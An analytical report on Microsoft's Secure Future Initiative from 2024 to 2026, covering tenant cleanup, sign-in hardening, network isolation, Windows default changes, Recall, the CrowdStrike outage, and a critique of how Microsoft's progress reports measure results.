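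| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million in total | 560,000 more | Not given |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 | Not given | 83,000 more | 1.4 million |
| Credentials confined to one side of a boundary | 110,000 certificate registrations | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Complete for production systems | 92% of staff productivity accounts | 99.6% of users and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
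| Locked-down devices | 15,000 issued in three months | 98,000 | Required for all production access | Not given |
| Network devices in a central inventory | More than 99% | More than 99% | All on production networks | Not given |
| Cloud resources closed to public access | Not given | Not given | "Thousands" | More than 732,000 |
| Production build pipelines on approved templates | 85% (commercial cloud) | Not given | Nearly all | Not given |

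### Finding, deleting and creating tenants

Microsoft had to find its tenants before it could secure or delete them. Microsoft's *Secure all tenants and their resources (Secure Future Initiative)* describes an inventory that sorts tenants by purpose. Production tenants run services, productivity tenants hold employees' everyday work, auxiliary tenants are for tasks such as testing and demonstrations, and ephemeral tenants exist only briefly. Each type has its own default protections, and Microsoft audits the inventory for tenants it can retire.

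Microsoft made most of the deletions early. It had removed 5.75 million tenants by September 2024 and another 550,000 by April 2025. If the 560,000 removals it reported in November 2025 had not already been counted, the total by then was about 6.9 million.

These totals do not measure how much safer Microsoft became. Many of the deleted tenants may have been empty, and a single tenant containing a powerful application could be more useful to an intruder than thousands of empty ones. Microsoft has not said how many tenants remain or how many of the deleted ones had access to its corporate systems.

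Deleting old tenants also achieves little if employees keep creating and abandoning new ones. By September 2024, Microsoft had a system that created test tenants with secure settings and a strict limit on how long they could exist. By April 2025, it was automatically registering every new tenant with its security emergency response system, which helps investigators find a tenant's owner during an attack. It later built a separate group of auxiliary tenants with strict access controls for testing software, giving demonstrations and working with partners.

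The approved test tenants matter because employees often look for ways around rules that slow them down. Microsoft acknowledged this in 2024 and said security standards should also make developers' work easier. The company said in *Operationalizing security* that keeping old risks from returning was harder than removing them.

Microsoft has also been replacing older systems inside the tenants it kept. By November 2025, it had moved more than 98% of resources from an old Azure management system to its successor, up from 88% in April. In its productivity environment, it had stopped using AD FS, the sign-in product that Andrew Harris had warned about.

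### Applications and the credentials they use

By September 2024, Microsoft had completed one full review of the applications in its production and productivity tenants and removed 730,000 unused ones. By April 2025, it was automatically managing the life cycle of every Entra ID application in production. This should prevent the kind of neglect that let Midnight Blizzard take over an old test application.

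The later counts are harder to interpret. If the 1.4 million applications reported in July 2026 are a running total, Microsoft removed nearly 600,000 in about eight months, after reporting only 83,000 in the previous period. It may have searched more places or changed what it counted as unused.

Applications still in use can also have more access than they need. In November 2025, Microsoft said its program to reduce high-level permissions was 78% complete and had moved thousands of applications to narrower ones. The remaining 22% matters because intruders would most want these high-level permissions, and the applications left until last may be the hardest to change.

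Microsoft has made more progress on confining credentials. If a test system and a production system share a secret or certificate, an attacker who copies it from the test system can enter production. Microsoft's controls keep each credential on one side of a security boundary, such as the boundary between two tenants. The company also marks certificates with the tenant and cloud they belong to, which helps staff notice one that turns up elsewhere. These controls might have kept Midnight Blizzard out of the corporate environment if Microsoft had applied them to the old test application in 2023.

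Managed identities are safer because Azure creates and replaces the application's credential itself, so employees never handle a secret that they could paste into an email. By April 2025, Microsoft had restricted 4.4 million managed identities in production to specific network locations, so someone who stole access to one would have trouble using it from anywhere else.

Microsoft tries to keep its remaining secrets, such as passwords and keys, out of places where intruders look. Its data-protection software can block employees from sharing them. This addresses part of the damage from the 2024 breach, in which stolen mail contained customers' secrets. In November 2025, Microsoft reported detecting and fixing 99.5% of working secrets in its code, though the code could still contain secrets that its scanners do not recognize.

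### Staff sign-in and the last 0.03%

Microsoft first required phishing-resistant sign-in for its production systems, then extended it to the accounts employees use for email and documents. Coverage of those accounts was 92% in April 2025. By November, Microsoft reported 99.6% across users and devices, with full coverage on iPhones and iPads and 99.97% on Android.

Strong sign-in can fail when an employee sets up a new account or loses a device, because an impostor may be able to obtain a temporary password sent by the help desk. By September 2024, Microsoft had introduced video identity checks for 95% of the users in its internal productivity environment, so they no longer had to share passwords during setup and recovery.

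The July 2026 figure of 99.97% is a percentage of user-device pairs. Microsoft did not publish the number of pairs, but a company with 223,000 employees, many of them using several devices, could plausibly have about a million. The remaining 0.03% would then be 300 pairs, compared with 4,000 at the November 2025 rate of 99.6%.

That is a large improvement, but attackers can automate much of the search for one of the 300 remaining accounts, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one. The danger also depends on whose accounts they are, since 300 administrators with exemptions would pose more risk than 300 new employees waiting for a security key.

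Microsoft can also count only the accounts and devices it knows about. The sign-in percentage might omit an account in a forgotten tenant, so it is only as reliable as Microsoft's inventory. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would never reach 100% on many of its standards, because the amount of work changes as it makes progress.

### Separate devices and temporary permissions

If an administrator reads email and manages cloud servers on the same laptop, a malicious attachment could infect the laptop and let an intruder use the administrator's access to the servers without stealing a password. Microsoft therefore gives administrators separate, locked-down devices for sensitive work.

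In November 2025, Microsoft said that all access to production across its tenants required a locked-down device. It had also moved higher-risk users to locked-down virtual desktops, which run in Azure instead of on the user's own computer. Microsoft warns customers that these measures cost money and make work less convenient.

Microsoft also limits how long administrators keep powerful permissions. With just-in-time access, an engineer requests a role for a task and loses it after a set time. An intruder who takes over the account between tasks gets only ordinary permissions. The intruder could still request the role, so the system works best when someone else must approve requests or unusual requests trigger an alert.

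By September 2024, Microsoft had built a system to find people with permanent access to production and, where possible, remove that access automatically. It had also cut the life of developers' personal access tokens for its code systems to seven days, and begun reviewing users' access to those systems every 180 days. By November 2025, administrators of the code systems had to request temporary access for tasks that required elevated privileges. Microsoft gave no company-wide figure for how much permanent access remained.

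### Closing off the network

Once an intruder controls one machine, a flat network may let them connect to many others. Microsoft's *Network isolation (Secure Future Initiative)* explains how to divide a network into segments and allow only the connections each service needs. This can limit what an intruder reaches after the first break-in, though it does not prevent that break-in.

Microsoft uses a tool called Network Security Perimeter to control traffic into and out of groups of cloud resources, such as databases and file stores. Administrators can start in learning mode, which shows them what connections the resources use, then switch to enforced mode, which blocks any connection the rules do not allow. Starting in enforced mode could cut off a program that nobody realized depended on one of these resources.

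In November 2025, Microsoft had about 1.1 million resources in learning mode and 500,000 in enforced mode. Only those in enforced mode had full protection. By July 2026, it had blocked direct access from the public internet to more than 732,000 resources. It also said isolation was "scaling across 1 million resources", wording that leaves unclear how many it had finished.

Microsoft was further behind in labeling the internet addresses its own services used. By November 2025, it had labeled only 21% of them, and it needs those labels to write precise rules about which services may communicate. Network isolation would have done little to stop Midnight Blizzard from stealing email, because the group read the mail through an interface that programs could reach over the internet.

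### Protecting the software before release

A build pipeline is a series of automated steps that turns source code into finished software and releases it. An intruder who controls a pipeline can reach every customer who installs the software, as the SolarWinds hackers did. Microsoft's approved pipeline templates include security checks that individual teams cannot easily leave out. By November 2025, nearly all of its production build pipelines and 94% of its release pipelines used the templates.

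Microsoft also requires developers to prove they are present by completing multifactor authentication when they add code to important products, so an intruder with a stolen session cannot quietly insert a change. This check covered 81% of production code branches in April 2025 and nearly all production code changes by November. A dishonest developer could still pass it, so Microsoft also requires a minimum number of people to approve changes.

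Outside code is another risk because developers often download free packages from public collections, where attackers can publish malicious ones. Microsoft directs its pipelines to internal collections that it can monitor, and in July 2026 its default settings prevented 83% of pipelines from reaching unapproved sources. The other 17% could attract attackers. The previous November, Microsoft had said a similar effort to isolate its build systems was about 89% complete, but the two figures may measure different things.

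### Newly acquired companies

Microsoft appointed a deputy security chief for mergers and acquisitions in response to Storm-0558's 2021 entry through a compromised Affirmed Networks laptop. In September 2024, Microsoft still listed its response to the Cyber Safety Review Board's related recommendation as in progress.

The program's objectives also require Microsoft to bring acquired companies' tenants up to its basic security standards and to admit only secure, managed and healthy devices to its own tenants. But neither the September 2024 report nor the later summaries describe what Microsoft checks before a new company connects, whether it searches the company's network for intruders, how long it keeps the two networks apart, or whether employees must replace their old laptops.

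A device can pass an ordinary health check while an intruder is hiding on it, so giving the Affirmed engineer a new laptop would have been a simple precaution. The newer rule requiring locked-down devices for production might not have stopped the intrusion, because the hackers used the engineer's account to read documents on the corporate network. Microsoft has not published how many acquired companies it has checked or how many intruders it has found in them.

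## Safer default settings and changes to Windows, 2024 to 2026

Deleting idle tenants and closing off networks protected the systems Microsoft runs itself. Customers run their own tenants and PCs, so Microsoft protects those largely through default settings. Since 2024 it has made several protections standard. It has also begun changing how Windows handles security software, after a faulty update from another company crashed about 8.5 million PCs.

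### Why defaults matter more than options

An optional protection works only if somebody knows about it, checks that it will not break anything, and turns it on. Many organizations have nobody to do this. Senator Wyden complained that Windows left customers to disable the RC4 cipher themselves.

A safer default applies even to customers who never change their settings, but it can stop old equipment from working, and the supplier then gets the complaints. If the supplier makes the safer setting optional, the work and the risk fall to its customers.

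Microsoft's *Windows security and resiliency* (2024) cites a survey that found 62% fewer security incidents on Windows 11, which turns on more protections by default than Windows 10. This is weak evidence that the defaults reduce incidents, because Windows 11 also tends to run on newer hardware.

### Logs, Azure sign-in and Microsoft 365

The email-access log that exposed Storm-0558 was a paid extra in 2023. Microsoft extended it to all US federal agencies in February 2024, regardless of license, and then to other standard customers. Microsoft keeps the records for 180 days and charges customers who want them kept longer.

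By November 2025, multifactor authentication was mandatory for all Azure users, according to Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). Microsoft began requiring it in October 2024 on the websites that administrators use to manage Azure, and extended the requirement to command-line tools a year later. Ordinary phone codes satisfy the requirement, as do phishing-resistant credentials. The requirement does not apply to programs that sign in with their own identities, such as the OAuth application that Midnight Blizzard took over.

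Baseline Security Mode is a group of recommended settings for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Office and Exchange Online. It reduces customers' exposure to older, riskier settings. It was still optional in July 2026, when Microsoft was advising customers to enable it, even though the company describes it as enforcing secure-by-default configurations. The case for turning it on automatically is strongest for new tenants, which have no old programs that the settings could break.

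| Protection | What the customer must do | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed email-access logs | Nothing | None for 180 days; longer storage costs money |
| Multifactor sign-in to manage Azure | Comply, because it is mandatory | None |
| Baseline Security Mode | Turn it on | None |
| Windows security updates without a restart | Nothing in new update policies; turn it on in older ones | Requires an eligible business license |

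### Retiring old protocols and ciphers

NTLM is an old Windows sign-in protocol in which a computer proves it knows a password by sending a value calculated from the password. An attacker who intercepts this exchange can relay it to another server and sign in as the user. Message signing prevents the attacker from continuing the session, because each later message needs a code that only the real computer can produce.

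Windows PCs began offering NTLM signing by default with the November 2026 update, according to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026). Microsoft added an auditing tool to find connections that do not use signing, since old storage devices and office printers may still depend on NTLM. That month Microsoft also fixed an Outlook flaw that attackers were already using to steal NTLM sign-in data. Signing makes relay attacks harder but does not remove NTLM, and Microsoft still recommended turning it off on workstations.

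Microsoft announced in December 2025 that by mid-2026 the servers that issue Windows sign-in tickets would stop using RC4 by default. Administrators could still allow it for equipment that needed it.

Full removal can take much longer. In Windows Server 2012, Microsoft disabled by default an old service for scheduling tasks on other computers, but the tools for managing it worked until an update described in Microsoft's *July 14, 2026—KB5101649 (OS Build 28000.2525)* (2026). During those 14 years, attackers had little to gain from the service unless an administrator had turned it back on.

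### Recall

On May 20, 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella's memo about putting security first, Microsoft announced Recall as a leading feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall captured the screen every few seconds, extracted the text and stored it in a searchable database on the PC. Microsoft planned to release it on June 18, turned on by default.

Microsoft emphasized that the data never left the PC and that Windows encrypted the disk. But disk encryption mainly protects a computer that is switched off or stolen. Once the user signed in, malicious software running under the same account could read the database. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, showed that the database stored its contents as readable text. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool that extracted it. James Forshaw, the researcher who had praised Windows' progress in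 2022, found that a program could bypass the folder's access restrictions without administrator rights.

The objection was serious because Recall gathered in one place information that an intruder would otherwise need months to collect. It could capture messages that the user later deleted, and it did not hide passwords that appeared on the screen.

On June 7, 2024, Microsoft said Recall would be off by default and that users would have to prove they were present with Windows Hello, which signs them in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. On June 13, the day Brad Smith answered questions about Recall in Congress, Microsoft postponed the general release. In September it published a redesign that encrypted Recall's screenshots and processed them in an isolated part of memory. The new version also tried to filter out passwords and card numbers, and users could remove it. Recall reached the public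 in April 2025, ten months late.

Security concerns therefore delayed Recall, a major feature, and the redesign dealt with the main technical objection. But Microsoft was days from shipping the first version when it changed its plans, and it did so only after outsiders had shown how to steal the data. Its own review should have caught that the first version stored everything on a user's screen in a readable database. The redesign also could not protect people who had never agreed to Recall but whose messages appeared on someone else's PC. For this reason, the messaging service Signal began blocking screen captures of its Windows app by default in May 2025.

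### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated the next day that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). Many of the machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion, CIO Dive reported.

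Part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the whole computer. The update contained new detection data, not program code. The data required 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20, so its kernel driver tried to read memory it should not have read. Windows closes an ordinary program that makes this mistake, but in the kernel the mistake crashes the computer. Falcon loaded again at each restart, so many machines kept crashing until someone repaired them by hand.

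The outage showed that another company's mistake could disable Windows, even without a cyberattack or a fault in Microsoft's code. In response, Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative in November 2024.

### Gradual updates and remote repair

In the simplest reform, Microsoft required companies in its antivirus partner program to send updates to a few machines first, watch for problems, and then expand in stages (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). CrowdStrike had sent its faulty data to all customers at once, so this rule could have limited the damage to a small fraction of the 8.5 million affected machines without any change to Windows.

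A second reform, quick machine recovery, helps PCs that cannot start. After repeated failures, Windows opens a recovery system that connects to the internet and downloads a repair from Microsoft. In June 2025 Microsoft said it would turn this feature on by default for the Home edition and let administrators decide for the Pro and Enterprise editions. Administrators have good reason to want control over outside repairs, but under this policy the organizations hit hardest in 2024 would have had to turn the feature on beforehand.

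Microsoft also added point-in-time restore, which returns a PC's programs, settings and files to an earlier state. It became generally available by July 2026 (Campus Technology, *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11*, 2026).

### Moving security software out of the kernel

The most ambitious change lets security products work from user mode, where ordinary programs run. Microsoft's *What's next* announced on November 17, 2026, that the Windows endpoint security platform, the interface this requires, was generally available on Windows 11.

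A security product subscribes to events through the platform, such as a program starting or a file changing. Windows monitors those events itself and notifies the product, which can have Windows block the action. The first version covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows stores its settings) and the part of Windows that manages internal resources. If a product or one of its rules prevents the PC from starting, Windows has ways to recover.

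While the platform was in development, experts outside Microsoft warned in a Cybersecurity Dive article that moving security software out of the kernel could weaken protection. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows internals specialist, said user-mode software detected a new program only after it had started, which might be too late. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, said malware running at the same level as a security product could shut it down. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET worried that customers would switch off protections that slowed their computers.

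The finished platform at least partly addresses Yosifovich's objection, because products can now block events as well as receive notice of them. Checking the concerns about tampering and speed requires testing real products, and few products were due before 2027. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first versions for the end of 2026, ESET for February 2027, CrowdStrike for the first quarter of 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI by the middle of that year.

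Security companies can adopt the platform and still keep code in the kernel, since Microsoft has not banned their kernel drivers. CrowdStrike said it would use the platform to "augment" its kernel protection. Anscombe thought the most likely outcome was that some software would stay in the kernel and some would run in user mode. Any product that keeps code in the kernel could still crash a PC, though less code there means fewer chances for a mistake.

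### Microsoft as both referee and competitor

Microsoft sells Defender, which competes with these products, and now controls an interface that its competitors may come to depend on. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* warned that security companies could lose some of their independence if they detect threats through a Microsoft component. A company that invents a new way to detect attacks might have to wait for Microsoft to supply the data it needs.

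In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that competing security products would have the same access to Windows as its own. After the CrowdStrike outage, a Microsoft spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that this promise prevented the company from closing off Windows as Apple had closed its system. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security design within competition law. Microsoft could close the kernel to security products and still provide equal access if it also moved its own product, Defender, out of the kernel.

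Microsoft's best reply is that it designed the platform with its competitors and kept the kernel open to them. Sophos praised the company's "thoughtful approach to equity among its security partners" in a statement that Microsoft published. That praise deserves some caution because participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and most of those that Cybersecurity Dive contacted declined interviews. Defender's own move will be more informative, but Microsoft planned only a preview for early 2027. Competitors will have a stronger complaint if Defender keeps kernel access that they lose.

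### Administrator rights, drivers and memory-safe code

Many people use their PCs from accounts with administrator rights, which malware can use to change the system. Administrator protection, a Windows feature, keeps these users on ordinary rights until a task needs more. Windows then asks the user to approve the task with Windows Hello, creates a temporary token for it through a hidden account, and destroys the token afterward. Malware can no longer quietly use the user's administrator rights, though it can still try to trick the user into approving a request.

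Microsoft ships Administrator protection turned off. This caution has some basis, because early users had trouble with remote connections and company-wide settings, as IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren* explained. The feature is already on in Microsoft's recommended security settings for organizations.

Drivers, the programs that operate devices such as printers and cameras, also bring a lot of outside code into the kernel. By July 2026, Windows 11 by default loaded only drivers signed through Microsoft's hardware certification program. Version 26H2, released that fall, makes an exception for a list of trusted older drivers, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026).

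Certification alone would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because Falcon's driver was certified and the error was in data that the driver read later. In May 2026 Microsoft began the broader Driver Quality Initiative, which encourages manufacturers to use Microsoft's standard drivers, or at least to run their own outside the kernel. Mynavi News' *Windows 11のクラッシュを減らす、Microsoftがメーカー製ドライバーへの依存縮小へ* (2026) noted that a standard driver covers only the functions that similar devices share, so a game controller with special lighting may still need its maker's driver.

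Microsoft is also gradually rewriting parts of Windows in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. New Surface for Business devices use Rust in their firmware, the software that starts the machine. In its 2024 announcement, Microsoft set no deadline or target for how much of Windows it would convert.

### The plan to run only signed software

Microsoft went further in February 2026, when it said in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* that Windows would move toward running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. A signature identifies the publisher and shows whether the program has changed since it was signed. It does not prove that the program is safe, but it makes malware harder to disguise and easier to trace.

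The plan could cause trouble for small developers who distribute unsigned programs, and for companies with old software that nobody maintains. Microsoft anticipated these concerns, saying that users and administrators could make exceptions for particular apps, that well-behaved existing apps would keep working, and that people could still install any app. Exceptions are necessary for compatibility, but an attacker may be able to talk a user into making one.

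By November the plan had produced a preview of Windows baseline protection, with general release planned for 2027. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* lists eight requirements, including a security chip, protected startup and certified drivers. A PC must meet all eight to pass, but none of them requires apps to be signed. For now, users who want Windows to block unverified apps can turn on Smart App Control, which since version 26H2 no longer requires a fresh installation of Windows.

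Windows Central's *Windows 11 is getting a security checkup* pointed out that developers could refuse to run their apps on PCs that fail the check. A bank might reasonably want this, but owners of older PCs could lose access to services even though Windows still runs.

Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026), a summary dated December 1, confirms that the endpoint security platform was generally available and baseline protection still in preview. The main Windows changes then stood as follows:

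| Change | Status in early December 2026 | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned Recall | Available on Copilot+ PCs | No |
| Quick machine recovery | Available | Yes in the Home edition; administrators decide for company PCs |
| Endpoint security platform | Available to security companies; most products due in 2027 | Depends on the product |
| Administrator protection | Available | No |
| Certified drivers only | Available | Yes, except for listed older drivers |
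| Baseline protection | In preview | No |
| Signed apps only | Announced, but not among the preview's requirements | No |

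## What the four progress reports measure

For most of the Secure Future Initiative, customers have to rely on what Microsoft publishes about its own systems, although they can check whether a Windows protection is on. The company released full progress reports in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, and a shorter update in November 2024. It has changed what it counts so often that readers can track few figures from one report to the next.

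### From standards to grades

Microsoft organized the first report around standards, which are rules that every relevant product or system must eventually meet. It described its progress on each standard in phrases such as "completed", "broad adoption" and "limited adoption", sometimes with a percentage, but gave no overall score.

An appendix covered 17 of the Cyber Safety Review Board's 25 recommendations. Microsoft marked two as complete and 13 as in progress, and wrote that it was "eager to collaborate" on the other two. The two marked complete were the board's first two, on a public reform plan and on putting security ahead of features. "Complete" was too generous for the first, because the board had asked for a plan with specific timelines and Microsoft's objectives still had no completion dates. The second mark is easier to defend because the board had asked Microsoft only to consider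 holding features back.

In April 2025 Microsoft began publishing grades for the program's 28 objectives. That November it matched its work to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a US government guide that sorts security work into six functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. The published mapping shows which functions each pillar serves, but not how well Microsoft performs them. In July 2026 Microsoft regrouped its progress under three themes: secure foundations, proactive defense and future-ready security.

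Paul Robichaux, who manages products at a data-protection company, wrote in Practical 365 that Microsoft had committed to quarterly reports. The four reports have come out seven or eight months apart, and Microsoft now calls them "periodic".

### Three objectives at their target

| Grade | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached target state | None reported | None reported | 3 |
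| Nearing completion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant progress | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Some progress | 12 | 11 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

Over 15 months, the number of objectives at or near completion rose from five to six, and the number with at least significant progress rose from 16 to 18. An objective can advance a long way without changing grade, so these counts can rise slowly despite the large gains in some individual figures.

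Microsoft does not explain in its summaries what each grade requires. In November 2025, it published a list of results by objective but included a grade for only one. It rated its protection of signing keys as "significant progress" after moving about 95% of its Entra ID signing machines to confidential computing. One high percentage was evidently not enough for "nearing completion", which suggests that Microsoft was not grading itself especially leniently.

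The objectives may also have changed. The November 2025 list has 29 entries, but Microsoft gave the total as 28 in the report's summary. The entry on secure devices begins with a description of signing keys, apparently copied from elsewhere on the page. Microsoft warns that its objectives "might shift over time", which is reasonable for a program that must respond to new kinds of attack.

A more important change is that none of the objectives on the November 2025 list includes a 100% target. In May 2024 Microsoft had promised 100% coverage in 18 of the 28 objectives. Microsoft may have just shortened the wording, but readers can no longer tell whether "target state" means the original target or an easier one. In its July 2026 summary, Microsoft did not name the three objectives that had reached their targets or give the total number of objectives.

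Microsoft could make its progress reports easier to compare by publishing the old and new wording of each objective and grading progress against both in at least one report. Companies that reorganize their divisions often recalculate earlier financial results for the same reason, so that investors can compare them with the new ones.

### Five measures from report to report

The table shows five of the program's main measures across Microsoft's reports and summaries. The 90% figure comes from the November 2024 update, as described in TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative* (2024).

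| Measure | Figures | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | 92% in April 2025; 99.6% in November 2025; 99.97% in July 2026 | Microsoft counted staff accounts, then users and devices, then user-device pairs |
| Cloud flaws dealt with inside Microsoft's time limit | 90% in November 2024; 73% in April 2025; 72% in November 2025 | Microsoft included more kinds of flaws, then left the rate out of its July 2026 summaries |
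| Production infrastructure in a central inventory | 97% in April 2025; more than 98% in November 2025 | Absent from the July 2026 summaries |
| Rules for detecting attacks | More than 200 added by April 2025; more than 250 in total by November 2025; more than 350 by July 2026 | Newer rules look more for unusual behavior |
| Software flaws | 1,096 published in 2025 by November; more than 550,000 fixed by July 2026 | Microsoft switched from flaws it published to flaws it fixed in outside code |

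An employee might use a laptop and a phone, with phishing-resistant sign-in only on the laptop. That employee is half protected if Microsoft counts employee-device pairs, but either fully protected or unprotected if it counts accounts, depending on its rule. Coverage almost certainly improved, but part of the rise from 92% to 99.97% could come from the change in counting.

Microsoft's definition of phishing-resistant sign-in was also loose at first. TechTarget asked which credentials counted, and a Microsoft spokesperson listed passkeys, biometrics and multifactor authentication (*Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*, 2024). Ordinary multifactor authentication, such as a phone code, is not phishing-resistant, though the spokesperson may just have been imprecise.

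The **time to fix cloud flaws** is the measure closest to customers' actual risk, since attackers can use a flaw until someone fixes it or blocks access to it. The share of flaws handled within the time limit fell from 90% to 73% after Microsoft extended the program to more products and less serious flaws. If Microsoft had met the limit for 90 of 100 flaws in the first period and 146 of 200 in the second, the rate would have fallen to 73% even though it handled 56 more flaws on time. Microsoft did not publish the number of flaws or the time limit with these rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. A separate rate for the original group of products and flaws would show whether Microsoft met the limit less often for them.

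In its advice to customers, Microsoft describes the 73% differently, as the share of vulnerabilities that it mitigated faster than before. With a 14-day limit, for example, a repair that took 20 days instead of 40 would be faster but still late. Neither description shows whether Microsoft achieved the 50% cut in repair time that it promised in November 2023.

The first report was more informative about why repairs were late. Microsoft found that it most often missed deadlines because it was slow to release repairs to its running services. Writing repairs faster would not solve that problem, so customers would benefit from knowing whether releases had since become quicker.

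**Inventory.** Microsoft needs to know what it owns before it can collect logs or install fixes. To report a percentage of all its infrastructure, it must also estimate how many machines are missing from its inventory, but its summaries do not explain how it does this. It could compare the inventory with purchase records and network scans, then publish how many unlisted machines each check found.

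The totals for detection rules are fairly consistent, but they measure activity. A company can have 350 rules and still miss an intruder, and staff may start ignoring a rule that produces too many false alarms. The State Department caught Storm-0558 with a rule that had given false alarms before. Microsoft was already testing its rules with simulated attacks in 2024, so it could publish the share of those attacks they caught.

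### What 34,000 engineers can mean

The most prominent figure in the first three reports was the size of the workforce. Microsoft claimed the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers in September 2024, and in April 2025 it specified that they had worked for 11 months. In November 2025 its main announcement gave 35,000, but *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025), published the same day, still gave 34,000. The company's two July 2026 summaries did not include a workforce figure.

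"Equivalent" means Microsoft added up many people's partial contributions. The total could represent 34,000 people working only on security, or 68,000 spending half their time on it. Microsoft said in the first report that it had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers, so the program would have used at most about a third of their combined working time.

The figure barely changed between June 2024 and November 2025, even as the work shifted from deleting old accounts to rebuilding sign-in systems, so it may be a rough allocation of staff rather than a count of hours worked. Microsoft could make it more useful by separating new work from routine maintenance and naming the projects it postponed.

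Microsoft also calls the program the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the claim because Microsoft, unlike in 2002, had not stopped developing its main software platforms. But stopping development is evidence of how highly a company prioritizes security, not of how large its security project is. By Microsoft's figures, the program had used more than 20 times as much labor by April 2025 as the 2002 Windows halt. No one can check whether it is the largest in history, because other companies and governments do not publish comparable totals.

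Even an accurate count of engineers would measure only effort. The number could fall because Microsoft had finished the work or because it had lost interest.

### Surveys and training

Microsoft reported in November 2025 that "engineering sentiment around security" had risen nine points since February 2024. Its summaries did not give the survey questions, the scale, the starting score or the number of people who answered. On a 100-point scale, a nine-point rise could have left sentiment at 59 or at 94, depending on where it started.

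February 2024 was also a low starting point because Microsoft had disclosed the Midnight Blizzard breach the month before. Morale may have recovered somewhat without any reform. Employees also know that their performance reviews now cover security, so they might answer favorably if they doubt the survey is anonymous. Microsoft would do better to ask employees whether they had delayed a release in the past six months to fix a security problem, and whether their manager had supported them. It could then compare the answers with its release records.

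The training figures refer to different courses:

- In April 2025, Microsoft reported that 99% of employees had completed two courses, Security Foundations and Trust Code. About 50,000 had taken part in its security academy, which would be a little over a fifth of the workforce.
- In November 2025, 95% had completed a course on AI-powered attacks that Microsoft had assigned in July.
- In July 2026, Microsoft reported that more than 99% of full-time employees had completed Trust Code, which was mandatory.

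The dip to 95% therefore does not mean that interest in training fell. All three rates show that Microsoft can get its staff to take a course, which is necessary but not difficult for a large employer. The last rate leaves out contractors, who can also have access to sensitive systems. Microsoft could test whether the training works by sending employees realistic fake phishing messages and publishing how many reported them and how quickly.

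### Counting flaws in a record year

Software companies label many of the security flaws they publish with numbers from a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Microsoft published 1,096 CVEs between January 2025 and its November report, and its own researchers found more than 48% of them. The total included 53 cloud flaws that required no action from customers. Microsoft began publishing critical flaws of that kind only in 2024, so some of the increase in its count came from greater openness.

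The number of published flaws then rose sharply across the industry. Microsoft estimated in its 2026 Digital Defense Report that the year's total would reach a record 72,000 (Help Net Security, *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*, 2026). By mid-November the total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft attributed the increase to language models.

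AI tools are finding flaws that were already in Microsoft's software, so these records do not show that the software suddenly became worse. Customers who install the fixes become safer, but attackers can use similar tools, and nobody knows how many flaws remain. Microsoft could get some idea by searching the same code repeatedly with equally capable tools. If each search found fewer serious flaws, the number remaining would probably be shrinking.

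Before the surge, Help Net Security's *Microsoft vulnerabilities* took slower growth in Microsoft's vulnerability total and a decline in critical flaws as signs that the company's security work was working. It also reported experts' warnings against reading too much into the program's early results. The severity trend is more useful than the total, but AI discovery makes both harder to interpret, because a tool may find some kinds of flaws better than others.

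In July 2026, Microsoft reported 550,000 fixes for critical and high-risk flaws in open-source code written by outside developers. That is several times the number of flaws recorded worldwide in 2026, so Microsoft almost certainly counted a flaw again each time it repaired another copy. The same is probably true of the roughly 3 million flaws a month that it fixes in containers, the packages in which it runs many cloud programs. Repairing every copy matters, but the count also rises with the amount of outside code a company uses.

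The flaws that attackers use before a fix is available are a better guide to harm. Repair speed is also becoming more important. Help Net Security reported that Microsoft's researchers found the median time from a flaw's discovery in the wild to a working attack had fallen to well under 24 hours. They also expected known but unrepaired flaws to pile up for several years. The July summaries' omission of the 2026 rate for on-time cloud repairs is therefore serious.

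### Outside checks and the case for publishing

No auditor, regulator or independent researcher appears to have published a check of the program's main figures. Outside experts who commented on the reports were mostly judging what Microsoft had written, without access to its systems.

Security specialists reacted mostly favorably to the first report. An editor at SANS (2024), a security training organization, wrote that Microsoft was "setting the standard". Kevin Beaumont, who had exposed weaknesses in Microsoft's Recall feature a few months earlier, called the report a good start, TechTarget reported. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in programs that pay researchers for finding flaws, called it promising.

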